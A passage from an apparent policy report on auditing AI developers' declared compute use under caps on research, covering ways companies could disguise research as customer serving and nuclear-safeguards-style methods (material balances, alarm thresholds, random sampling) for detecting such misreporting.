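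Neither company was under a cap, so neither had a reason to hide these switches. Such switches are ordinary management, so an auditor can't treat one as suspicious in itself. The log has to record when each switch happened and which jobs ran afterwards.

To measure how much time such switching could free up, Shi and colleagues spent a week tracking 1,100 H20s that served less popular models. They estimated that other work could have used up to 38% of the chips' time. Chips serving popular models would have less time to spare. About 3,000 more chips held models that received no real customer requests, which the company kept ready for later tests or in case it had to return to an older version. A developer could declare all those unused hours as customer serving, even though no customer was using the chips at the time.

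### How much research this could hide

In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a 20% cap on research compute, customer serving takes 51% of the fleet. If a tenth of those hours were really research, the true research share would be about 25%:

| Serving hours that are really research | Hidden research, as a share of the fleet | True share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 22.6% |
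| 10% | 5.1% | 25.1% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 30.2% |

For the example developer, a tenth comes to 17.1 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks, or 51,000 H100s running continuously. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make research about 11% faster than the cap allows if labor stayed the same.

A developer could also use these hidden hours to exceed a cap on internal research inference. In the earlier example, the cap limited agents to 1.4% of the fleet. Another 5.1% would bring them to 6.5%, more than four times the cap.

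A developer could hide this much without turning customers away. Gao and colleagues cite a day of traffic at Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. Suppose the example developer sets aside 510,000 H100-equivalents for customers, just enough for a peak of that size. Customers would need only 300,000 on average. The other 210,000 are 21% of the fleet, slightly more than the whole research allowance. The surplus would be smaller if the developer sold discounted batch processing at quiet times.

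Research can escape the count in several ways, and comparing the declaration with customers' bills exposes only some of them:

| What the developer does | Where the hours appear | Would customers' bills reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Books its own research as serving | Customer serving | Yes, if the auditor knows how many tokens an hour should produce |
| Has an affiliate or contractor pose as a customer | Customer serving | No, because the bills are genuine |
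| Does research through another company's service | The other company's customer serving | Only in the other company's books |
| Trains on customers' conversations | Customer serving | No |
| Labels research as safety work or idle time | Safety work or idle time | No |

### Matching serving hours to tokens, payments and accounts

Real customers have accounts, use tokens, and often pay. An auditor can compare these records with the declared serving hours, but first has to know how many tokens a chip should generate in an hour.

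Public tests give only a rough estimate of how many tokens a chip can generate per hour. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from a server with eight H100s, or about 10 million per chip-hour. vLLM, another inference software project, reports 2,200 per second on an H200, or 7.9 million per chip-hour.

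Suppose a developer declares 10 million chip-hours for serving a DeepSeek model, and its customers used 80 trillion output tokens. At SGLang's rate, generating those tokens should have taken 8.0 million chip-hours, so a fifth of the declared hours look like hidden research. At vLLM's rate, it should have taken 10.1 million, so serving customers would account for all the declared hours. The auditor therefore has to measure the rate on the developer's own servers, with the developer's models and typical traffic.

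Comparing the records hour by hour would help more than comparing totals. If customers use half as many tokens at 3 a.m. as at noon but the number of serving chips stays the same, the auditor can ask what the spare chips were doing. An honest developer may have left them idle, in which case the job log should show no other work on them.

Payments are a less reliable measure. In early 2025, DeepSeek used about 43,500 chip-hours a day to serve customers, which would have cost about $87,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The company put its theoretical revenue at about $562,000 a day but earned less, because its website was free, it gave discounts at night, and one of its two models was cheaper. An auditor who expected a fixed revenue per chip-hour would have found a large gap with an innocent explanation. Auditors would also need to check free accounts separately, because a developer could create thousands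 of them for its agents.

Developers might not be able to hide research by breaking it into many small, customer-sized jobs. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect work that a developer has split up to avoid regulation.

The main drawback of these checks is that they expose confidential information. The auditor would see who the developer's customers are, how much they use and what they pay, all of which would be valuable to competitors.

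### An affiliate or contractor as the customer

Lifland and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an outside company uses a developer's models to generate training data or run rollouts and sends the results back. Suppose a contractor buys $50 million of inference from the developer, has agents produce a dataset, and sells it to the developer for $52 million. The customer, the tokens and the payments are all real, so an auditor can notice the arrangement only by looking at what the developer buys from its own customers.

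An affiliate could return the results for free, leaving no second payment to find. The auditor would then have to trace where the developer's training data and new methods came from. The auditor should also find out who controls the developer's largest customers and any company that rents chips from it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers already rent out spare capacity, so a new rental customer would not stand out by itself.

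As a remedy, Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside suppliers. This would be hard to follow, because data suppliers increasingly use AI themselves and can't easily prove that a dataset contains none of its output. A milder rule would let the developer buy the data but count the computing used to generate it as research. The supplier would then have to report how many hours of computing it used.

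Lifland and colleagues think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify serving hours if penalties were harsh, though they would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company. Whistleblowers may be especially useful against false customers, because employees of two companies would probably know about the scheme.

### Research through another company's service

A developer can also have its research agents use a competitor's model. The competitor correctly declares these chip hours as customer serving. The developer has no chips to declare for this work, so the research doesn't appear in its declaration.

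Developers already buy a great deal of inference from one another. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, relays a Financial Times report that Google could not supply as much computing power as Meta wanted for Gemini. The limits affected Meta's internal projects, and the company told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. According to the report, Meta used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, not for AI research, but a bill for tokens would not show the difference.

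The remedy is to add purchased inference to the buyer's declaration, in line with the first principle in *Practical Principles*. The purchased hours must be counted in both the buyer's total and its research line, or the account will no longer balance.

Suppose the example developer uses its full 20% allowance, 67.2 million H100-equivalent hours, and buys another $10 million of inference for research. Under the earlier assumptions about chip prices, the purchase comes to 1 to 3 million hours. At the upper end, research rises to 70.2 million of 339 million hours, or 20.7%, which puts the developer over the cap. The seller could narrow the estimate by reporting the hours it used. It would still declare them as customer serving, with a note naming the buyer, so that a regulator adding up both declarations could count them only once.

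This would force companies to reveal their suppliers and how much they buy. They would also have to sort purchased inference by purpose, as they do with their own. Otherwise, Meta's content moderation would count as AI research.

### Training on customers' conversations

A developer can serve real customers and later train on the conversations. Such data has become more important to AI development. Epoch AI points out that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the main training run took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, but developers now also rely heavily on model-generated data and on training one model to imitate another.

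Dean and Larsen count the chip hours used to generate customer conversations as research compute if the developer trains on those conversations, even if it paraphrases them first. In their example without a cap, customer traffic uses 21% of the fleet, and the company trains on about a tenth of that traffic, which accounts for 2% of the fleet. When research is capped at 20% of the fleet, customer traffic grows to about 52%, but the company trains only on conversations that account for 1% of the fleet. If it still trained on a tenth of the traffic, those conversations would use up about 5 of the 20 percentage points allowed for research.

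The developer may not decide to use a conversation for training until months after the declaration. It could also collect conversations while a cap is in force and train on them once the cap ends. Lifland and colleagues raise a related concern that companies might generate data during a pause for later use. Auditors therefore need to check new training datasets against old customer logs and correct the earlier declarations.

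Chip-hours are also a poor measure of what the developer gains. A few thousand conversations in which experts correct a model's mistakes may take very little computing and still be worth more than a large experiment. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to train on customer data at all. Auditors could enforce this more easily than a count, but developers would lose one of their best ways to learn where their models fail. A strict ban would also stop them from using records of real misuse to improve safety classifiers, unless the regulator made an exception.

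### Customers whose data is not retained

The auditor has no transcripts for customers with zero data retention. If such customers made up 30% of serving (an invented figure), the auditor would have no transcripts for 15% of the example developer's fleet, which is equal to three quarters of the 20% research allowance.

Zero data retention is becoming more common. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that OpenAI began to offer it in August to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Because the terms vary between providers, an auditor should first find out which records still exist.

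If a developer really deletes conversations, it can't train on them later. Auditors can check the deletion without reading any customer's text. Lagonsin (2026), in *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*, describes a scheme by the cloud company Vercel in which an independent security firm inspects a provider's code and infrastructure and tests how the provider handles live traffic. Three providers had begun such audits by late November.

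To find false customers, the auditor would have to rely on the remaining records, such as the account's owner, payments, token counts and the network the requests came from. It could also ask for a classifier that reads each request while the model processes it and stores only a label. OpenAI's new safety system is meant to spot patterns of misuse without exposing the content, and a similar one could estimate how much computing time went to AI research. But universities and other companies also do AI research as customers, so the auditor could use the labels only to decide which accounts to investigate. It would also have to check that the developer had not altered the classifier.

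A regulator could refuse this option to affiliates and to contractors that supply the developer with data. Other customers could keep their privacy if they let the auditor confirm who they are.

### Limits that depend less on labels

Under a cap on research, the developer gains by reporting research under any other category. A floor for customer serving removes some of that incentive. If 70% of the fleet must serve customers, it doesn't matter whether the developer labels the remaining hours as research, safety work or idle time, and the auditor can concentrate on the 70%. But a floor also gives the developer more to gain from passing research off as customer serving. If a tenth of the required serving hours were research, that would be 7% of the fleet, more than the 5% that Lifland and colleagues' floors leave for everything else. A developer without enough real customers would also be tempted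 to give inference away.

Counting all uses of chips alike would remove the incentive to mislabel them. A limit on the total number of chips counts them this way, but it restricts customers as much as researchers. For waiting periods, Lifland and Dean distinguish rules that cover only internal use from "uniform" ones that also cover outside use. Under a uniform rule, a developer could not get around the wait by having an outside company use the new model for AI research. To enforce the rule, though, somebody would have to detect which customers were doing such research, or the developer would have to delay the release for everyone.

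A regulator could also require the developer to reserve certain chips for customers and block research accounts from using them. The auditor could check the settings and look for research jobs on the reserved chips. This would deal with research that the developer books as serving, but not with false customers. It would also leave idle any reserved chips that customers don't need at quiet times, which was up to 210,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example.

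A compromise is to permit switching and record every change. The software that makes switching fast can supply the record. Ant's system, for example, already bills each service for the time it holds the chips. Requiring a full restart at each switch would be stricter. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, when restoring a customer's model took 4 minutes instead of 5 seconds, the share of chip time that could be lent fell from about 48% to 8%, because lending more would have made customers wait too long. A restart requirement would block legitimate batch work as well as research.

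### Cankaya's objection to aggregate checks

Most of the remedies above rely on customers, suppliers and banks that keep their own records. In an agreement between rival countries, a government could order all of them to support the same false declaration. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies conspire to deceive the inspectors.

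Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as the shares of computing used for training and inference, would not be enough to prevent covert AI development. Under the agreement he imagines, states might have to get each AI system approved before using it, and they would not be allowed to use even approved systems for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. A state could break these rules without changing any of the totals. The hardest violation to catch would be using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as having agents do research on chips declared for customers.

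Cankaya would therefore collect evidence on every job. Devices on the data center's network would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, while the state kept the traffic. Inspectors could later demand a random sample. A secure computer on the site would check the sample against the fingerprints and rerun it, and the inspectors would learn only whether the jobs followed the rules. The equipment is not yet ready to deploy, but he thinks it should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

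Totals can still limit the size of a violation, because a developer can hide research only in hours that inspectors have not confirmed as something else. If inspectors confirm nine tenths of the serving hours and all of the safety work and idle time, a developer that declares a 20% research share can't have a true share above about 25%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor unchanged, research would then run at 65% of its rate before the cap instead of 58%, so most of the slowdown would remain even if nobody found the hidden research.

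Cankaya's standard allows this reply, since he wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Whether 5% of a fleet is too small to matter depends on the rule. Diverting that much would weaken a cap on research compute, but it could defeat a cap on internal research inference or a ban on using one model.

The reply also requires inspectors to confirm the serving hours without trusting the state's records. *Inference-only verification* would partly meet this need. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines it as establishing that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. This would rule out training on chips declared for customers, but research agents that use a permitted model would still pass, because their work is inference too. To catch them, inspectors would need a way to check what the model was asked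 to do.

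## How large a gap to tolerate, and the chance of catching a false declaration

Even a good audit leaves some chip-hours unconfirmed. A regulator has to decide how large a gap it will accept before it asks questions, and what chance it wants of catching a developer that hides research in that gap. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, because when a plant handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the amount it measures at the end of the year never exactly matches the amount in its records.

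### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors divide a plant into areas and balance the books for each one. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the remainder material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = starting stock + additions − removals − measured final stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. According to its books, it should have 150 kg left. If the staff measure 147 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Someone may have stolen the missing plutonium, but it may also be stuck inside a pipe, or the scales may be slightly off.

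To judge which is likely, inspectors estimate the standard error of the MUF, the typical gap that measurement errors alone would produce. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for separately stored waste.

The rule is stricter for things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Their MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or diversion. AI chips can be counted too, so an auditor shouldn't excuse 500 missing B200s as measurement error. Chip-hours are more like the powder, because some of them have to be estimated. A job log records most of them exactly, but outages, pauses between jobs and shared chips require estimates, and an outside check such as an electricity meter has errors too.

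The IAEA also needs to know how much missing material matters. Its *significant quantity* is the approximate amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture, and is 8 kg for plutonium. An advisory group proposed this number in 1977, along with goals for how quickly and reliably inspectors should notice a loss. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The reliability goals were a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

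### The Rokkasho plant

At a large plant, these goals can be out of reach. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990, the physicist Marvin Miller estimated the smallest loss that inspectors there could reliably detect, using the IAEA's own formula:

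**detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × material processed between inventories**

With an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the answer was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The formula implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium pass through the plant each year, so one standard error of measurement is 75 kg, or about nine significant quantities. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed nuclear agreement quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's concern that, under Japan's plans, 200 to 300 kg could remain unaccounted for every year.

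The measurements at Rokkasho met the international standard, which allowed an error of 1%. Lyman found that the IAEA still expected the same error in 2001. The problem was that the plant handled so much material that even 1% of it was a large amount. AI companies with a million chips have the same problem.

### An alarm for missing chip-hours

The unexplained balance in a compute declaration corresponds to the MUF. Suppose an auditor can estimate it with a standard error of 2% of the available chip-hours. This is an assumption, and a somewhat optimistic one, since the electricity check had an error of 3% even with meters inside the site. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. The auditor can then work out an alarm level and the chance of catching a false declaration:

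1. The regulator accepts false alarms in 5% of honest declarations. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the center.
2. The alarm level is therefore 1.645 × 2% = 3.3% of the available chip-hours.
3. A developer that hides exactly 3.3% sets off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to enlarge it.
4. To catch a developer with 90% probability, the hidden amount has to be 1.282 standard errors above the alarm level, or 1.282 × 2% = 2.6%. On a bell curve, 90% of results lie above the point 1.282 standard errors below the center.
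5. Adding the two gives 3.3% + 2.6% = 5.9%.

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer | Share of available hours | Million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks | H100-equivalents running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0% | 6.7 | 20,000 |
| Alarm level | 3.3% | 11.1 | 33,000 |
| Hidden amount caught with 90% probability | 5.9% | 19.7 | 59,000 |

The 3.29 in the formula for Rokkasho comes from the same steps, with a 95% chance of detection instead of 90%, so it is 1.645 + 1.645.

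Smaller amounts usually go undetected. A developer that hid 2% of its chip-hours would set off the alarm in 26% of declarations. One that hid 1% would set it off in 13%, not much more often than an honest company. The hidden hours could be any kind of *research compute*, from agents to a training run, and the balance would not show which.

Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms. He compares them to airport security after 2001, where most people tolerate extra searches as the price of stopping an attack. For a compute declaration, however, accepting more false alarms would gain the auditor little:

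| False alarms per honest declaration | Alarm level | Hidden share caught with 90% probability | False alarms per year among five honest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 0.13 |

Each developer files 26 declarations a year. If 5% of honest declarations trigger a false alarm, an honest developer has a 74% chance of at least one in a year. A regulator that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would therefore wrongly accuse most honest developers within a year.

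Better measurement helps much more. Halving the standard error halves both the alarm level and the amount a developer can hide. An auditor who had only the electricity check with published figures, which has an error of 17%, would have a 90% chance of noticing hidden chip-hours only if they made up half of the developer's total.

### What a year of declarations adds

Random errors partly cancel over time, because an auditor who overestimates the outages in one period may underestimate them in the next. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of periods, so over 26 periods it falls from 2% to 0.39%. An auditor who tests the yearly average could then catch a steady diversion of 1.15% with 90% probability.

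But some errors are the same every time. If the logging software rounds each job up to a full hour, it overstates declared use in every period, and averaging 26 overstatements does not remove the bias. Nuclear inspectors usually estimate both random and systematic errors for each measurement method, according to a review by Bonner and colleagues (2017).

| Illustrative arithmetic, with a total standard error of 2% in each period | Standard error of the yearly average | Steady diversion caught with 90% probability |
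|---|---|---|
| All of the error is random | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| A constant bias of typically 1%, the rest random | 1.06% | 3.1% |
| All of the error is a constant bias | 2% | 5.9% |

In the middle row, the bias accounts for only a quarter of the squared error in each period but nearly all of the error over the year. More declarations would hardly help, so the auditor would have to find the cause of the bias and remove it.

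A developer might discover a consistent error in the audit before the auditor does, because it knows what its chips did and sees the balance the auditor calculates. After a few periods, it could work out that the auditor routinely misses 1% of its chip-hours and use that 1% for undeclared research at no extra risk. The auditor should therefore vary its methods from time to time and keep some of the details from the developer.

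Two plants at Tokai in Japan had gaps that built up over years. At the plutonium fuel plant, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. The MUF grew to about 69 kg by 1994, nearly nine significant quantities, according to Lyman. At the plant that processed spent fuel, the total after 25 years was 206 kg, or nearly 3%, below what the operators had expected. An official attributed the shortfall mostly to measuring shortcomings and miscalculations, Dawn reported. The Japanese organisation CNIC points out in *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that yearly gaps below one significant quantity may add up to more than one over several years. The IAEA therefore tracks the cumulative MUF as well as the result for each period.

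Auditors of AI companies need both tests too. A developer that secretly used 20% of its fleet for two weeks would almost certainly set off the alarm for that period, but those hours are less than 0.8% of the year's total. If the errors are independent, a developer that hid 2% in every period would exceed the alarm level about seven times a year, compared with once or twice for an honest company, and seven alarms would be convincing even though one would not.

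A yearly test is also slow. In 2005, the THORP plant in Britain discovered a leak of about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium. Its accounting department saw the first signs before any safety system did, but the leak had already lasted eight months. Miller calculated that weekly balances would let inspectors detect the sudden loss of a single significant quantity at a large plant. Lyman considers weekly inventories impractical, because cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week. Compute accounting can be done more often, because software can close a balance every day without stopping the chips. If the error stayed at 2% of a day's hours, the auditor would have a 90% chance of catching a one-day diversion of 1.4 million H100-equivalent hours at the example developer.

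### False records that balance

So far, this section has considered a developer that leaves work out of its records and hopes the resulting gap is small enough to pass as error. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent diversion into MUF. A more careful developer could falsify its records so that no gap appears, for example by logging research as customer serving. This is like a nuclear plant operator removing plutonium from a container and leaving its full weight in the books. No alarm level would reveal the falsification, because the balance stays at zero.

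Some entries in a declaration are especially useful to a cheat because inspectors seldom verify them. The IAEA calls these "MUF tuners", after "material unaccounted for". Its examples include waste and discarded material, since an operator can adjust the reported amounts until the MUF reaches the desired value. An AI developer could use reported outages and idle time in the same way. A company with 10 million unexplained chip-hours could report an extra 10 million chip-hours of downtime.

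To catch false records, inspectors measure a random sample of items themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. An auditor can do the same with computing jobs.

### How many jobs to sample

If a share *f* of the entries in a log is false, and the auditor examines *n* entries chosen at random, then

**probability of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a fraction *f* of the log's entries are false and an auditor checks *n* entries at random, the chance of missing every false entry is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% false entries and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same share of false entries, 300 checks give almost the same chance in a log of ten million jobs as in one of a hundred thousand.

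| Share of false entries | Random picks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 30 project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish would probably reveal a large fraud but not a small one. If a tenth of the exempt compute were actually capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. Repeating the sampling makes detection more likely, whereas repeating a balance with a constant bias does not. Over 26 declarations the company would publish 780 descriptions, which would almost certainly include a misclassified project even if the share were 1%.

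The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry it picks. If it recognises only half of them, perhaps because the developer has prepared convincing paperwork, the chance of finding a 1% false share with 300 picks falls from 95% to 78%. If one kind of false entry fools the auditor every time, a larger sample will not help to catch that kind.

### A few large entries or many small ones

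Developers can also exploit the way the auditor draws the sample. Suppose a log has a million entries for customer serving and safety work, with 100 million chip-hours in total. The developer could hide its research in ten enormous jobs or in 50,000 tiny ones:

| Illustrative arithmetic for 300 random picks | Share of entries | Share of chip-hours | Chance of finding one if every entry is equally likely | Chance if selection is proportional to chip-hours |
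|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false jobs of 500,000 chip-hours | 0.001% | 5% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| 50,000 false jobs of 1 chip-hour | 5% | 0.05% | Almost 100% | 14% |

An auditor who gave every log entry the same chance of being selected would almost certainly miss the ten large jobs, even though they use a hundred times as many chip-hours as the 50,000 small ones. For a cap on research compute, the auditor should make each entry's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen propose for their project descriptions. A simple method is to pick a random chip and a random minute and check what the chip was doing then. This also works for customer serving, where one continuously running program may appear in the log as a single huge entry.

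Small entries matter more for a cap on *internal research inference*, because agents themselves use few chip-hours. The auditor could draw a second sample in which every entry is equally likely to be picked. The auditor could also look for small jobs that belong together, which Seferis and Fist consider feasible when a developer has split up its work.

Another option is to examine all the largest jobs and sample the rest. In the example, the total is 100 million chip-hours, so at most 1,000 entries can have 100,000 chip-hours or more. The IAEA follows a similar principle when it sorts material into groups of like items before sampling.

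The precision an auditor needs depends on how the developer cheats. Nuclear inspectors find a missing container by counting, and a partly emptied one by weighing it or measuring its radiation, with an error of 1% to 10%. To find a small amount missing from every container, they need laboratory analysis with an error of 0.1% to 1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A job declared as serving but used entirely for research is like the missing container. A customer cluster that also runs some rollouts for research is harder to detect, because the auditor would have to measure how many tokens its customers received. If the developer overstates every serving job by 1%, a rough check would pass every entry in the sample, even though all of them are false.

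### When honest mistakes turn up in the sample

A single false weight in a nuclear plant's records may justify an investigation. But sorting the jobs in a compute log by purpose is partly a matter of judgment, and an honest company will get some wrong. If its classifier mislabels 2% of entries, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors, so finding one would not prove that the company was dishonest.

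If the auditor raises the alarm at 11 or more mistakes, an honest company would trigger it about 4% of the time. The auditor would have a 90% chance of catching a dishonest company if about 5% of its entries were wrong, including 3 percentage points of deliberate errors. A sample that could find a 1% false share in a log without honest mistakes can reliably find only a 3% false share in an ordinary log. A larger sample or a more accurate classifier would narrow the difference. The auditor can also check the direction of the errors, because honest mistakes should put some customer work under research, while deliberate ones nearly always make the research look smaller.

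For known chips, sampling can still catch smaller false declarations than the balance test can. Under a 20% cap, customer serving takes about 171 million of the example developer's H100-equivalent hours in two weeks. If the developer deliberately mislabelled 3% of those, that would be 5.1 million hours, or about 15,000 H100s running continuously. The balance test reliably detects only gaps of 59,000 H100s or more. But an auditor can sample only the records it has, so it needs the chip count and the balance test to reveal work that the developer never logged.

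### The 6% audit error

The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach with stronger auditing suggests an upper limit on how much a company could hide without detection. It is close to the 5.9% in the earlier calculation, so an auditor would need a standard error of about 2% to have a 90% chance of catching a company that hid that much. If the 6% were itself a standard error, the auditor would not have a 90% chance of catching a company until it hid 17.6% of its chip-hours, more than an entire 15% research budget.

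The effect of a 6% error also depends on whether it is a share of all compute or of the research budget. If it is 6% of all compute, the example developer could hide 60,000 H100-equivalents. Its 15% cap allows 150,000 for research, so the hidden compute could add 40% to the research budget and raise the true research share to 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor unchanged, research would then run 16% faster than at the cap. If the error is 6% of the research budget, the developer could hide only 9,000 H100-equivalents and speed up its research by less than 3%.

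The stricter the cap, the more an error of 6% of all compute matters:

| Limit | Share of the fleet | 6% of the fleet as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown | 20% | 30% |
| The cap in their estimate of a one-year delay | 15% | 40% |
| An example cap in Lifland's argument for declarations | 10% | 60% |
| The invented cap on internal research inference from the earlier example | 1.4% | More than 400% |

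Without a cap, the same error would do little harm, because the public would still know far more than it does now if a developer declared a research share of 66%, give or take 6 percentage points.

To keep the true research share below 15% despite an audit error of 6 percentage points, a regulator could let companies declare only 9%. By Greenblatt's formula, an honest company would then do research at 41% of its former rate, while one that hid the full 6 points would reach 51%. The lower cap would therefore make cheating more tempting and punish companies that comply. It would be fairer to subtract each company's own audit error from the 15%. A company that gave its auditor enough access to reduce the error to 2 points could then declare 13%, so it would have a reason to provide that access.

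### A significant quantity of research compute

An error of 6% is acceptable if hiding that much research would do too little harm to defeat the purpose of the limit. The IAEA can judge what error is acceptable for plutonium because a bomb requires a certain amount of it, but research has no comparable minimum. In a month, ten thousand chips may produce nothing useful or a much better training method.

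Several proposals contain something like a significant quantity of compute, but none sets one for a company's research as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to the nuclear definition. They describe a threshold above which a violation becomes possible, and conclude that inspectors must monitor every group of chips that exceeds it. Their analysis is meant to work for any threshold, so they don't choose a number. MIRI's draft treaty sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but this is based on the time a hidden cluster would need for a banned training run.

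Another possible standard is the scale of violation that Baker and colleagues want to catch, which is thousands of chips for several months. If that means 5,000 H100s for three months, it comes to 10.9 million chip-hours. The balance test would do poorly by this standard. For a single declaration at the example developer, the auditor can reliably detect a gap of 19.7 million hours, nearly twice the standard. Over a year, the detectable percentage falls, but the number of hours rises because the auditor adds up 26 periods. For the auditor to reliably detect it, the developer would have to hide 100 million hours if the errors are only random, or nine times the standard, and 270 million with the 1% bias, or 25 times the standard. The latter multiple is not far from the 30 significant quantities at Rokkasho.

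A regulator could instead start from the effect it wants to prevent. Suppose it decides that hidden research matters once it makes a company's progress 10% faster than a 15% cap allows. Greenblatt's formula gives the amount of compute this takes, and the earlier steps, worked backward, give the accuracy the auditor needs:

| Illustrative arithmetic for the example developer, with labor unchanged | Hidden research as a share of the fleet | H100-equivalents | Standard error needed |
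|---|---|---|---|
| Research 5% faster than the cap allows | 1.7% | 17,000 | 0.6% |
| Research 10% faster | 3.5% | 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Research 16% faster | 5.9% | 59,000 | 2.0% |

The last column assumes a 90% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate in a single period. The results depend on Greenblatt's uncertain exponents and on treating all hidden research as equally useful, but a developer would probably run its most valuable experiments on the hidden chips. The amounts are much smaller for a limit on agents alone. If the cap were 1.4% of the fleet, a company could double its agents with 14,000 H100-equivalents, and the auditor would need a standard error of about 0.5%.

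The IAEA sets a time limit for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of each material, based on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts. Pure plutonium compounds take one to three weeks and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months, so inspectors aim to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year. For research compute, the equivalent is how long a hidden project needs to produce a useful result. Many experiments take only days, and the company keeps what it has learned even if the auditor later finds the chips.

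The amount would also need regular revision. The IAEA's detection goals did not change between 1990 and 2005, according to Lyman, but developers can get the same result from fewer chips as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given advance halved every year, an auditor who could barely detect a 10% speed-up this year would need twice the accuracy next year for a fleet of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which an enforcement method stops working its *enforcement breaking point*.

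One risk is that regulators will define the significant quantity as whatever auditors can measure. The IAEA did something similar when it could not detect the loss of 8 kg at large plants. It adopted a relaxed goal based on what its instruments could then detect, and by 1991 it had dropped that goal from its published criteria. Lyman suspects that this helped to hide how poorly the accounting worked. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to tolerate a 6% gap because auditors can measure to that precision, without asking how much research the 60,000 H100-equivalents in that gap could do.

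## Resolving an unexplained gap, and who does the checking

An alarm means only that the unexplained balance is larger than measurement error usually produces. With 26 declarations a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest developer sets off one or two alarms a year. The auditor therefore needs a routine for finding the cause that starts with easy steps and becomes intrusive only if the answers don't withstand scrutiny.

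### Six steps after an alarm

An appendix to the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues deals with ambiguous findings. They suggest asking for clarification first, then looking harder at the suspicious site or team, and then using methods too intrusive for everyday checks. For a compute declaration, the steps could be:

1. The developer looks for mistakes in its records and corrects them.
2. The auditor requests the original logs from the servers and the cloud provider.
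3. The auditor re-runs a random sample of jobs and compares the results and running times with the log.
4. The auditor interviews the people who ran the jobs, one at a time, and looks for contradictions.
5. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips and read the meters.
6. If the hours are still unexplained, the regulator decides whether to declare non-compliance.

Nuclear inspectors often respond to an ambiguous finding by re-establishing the plant's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. This can resolve the finding because plutonium stuck in a pipe can still be measured. Chip-hours leave nothing behind to measure, so an auditor can recount the chips but can learn what they did last week only from records made at the time. Keeping those records is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and outputs for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of the inference.

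Re-running a job is hard because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Models choose words partly at random, so the developer has to save the starting values of its random number generators. In some models, the answer also depends on which other requests the chip was processing, so the auditor has to repeat the whole batch. Chips may also add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to deal with each problem, such as using whole-number arithmetic, but the developer would have to adopt them before the alarm.

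### A 4% gap with two possible causes

Suppose 13.4 million of the example developer's H100-equivalent hours, or 4% of its total, are unexplained. They all come from one leased building with 17,600 B200s, which is on the chip list but missing from the job log. The developer replies that the chips were serving customers and that a software fault kept their records out of the central log.

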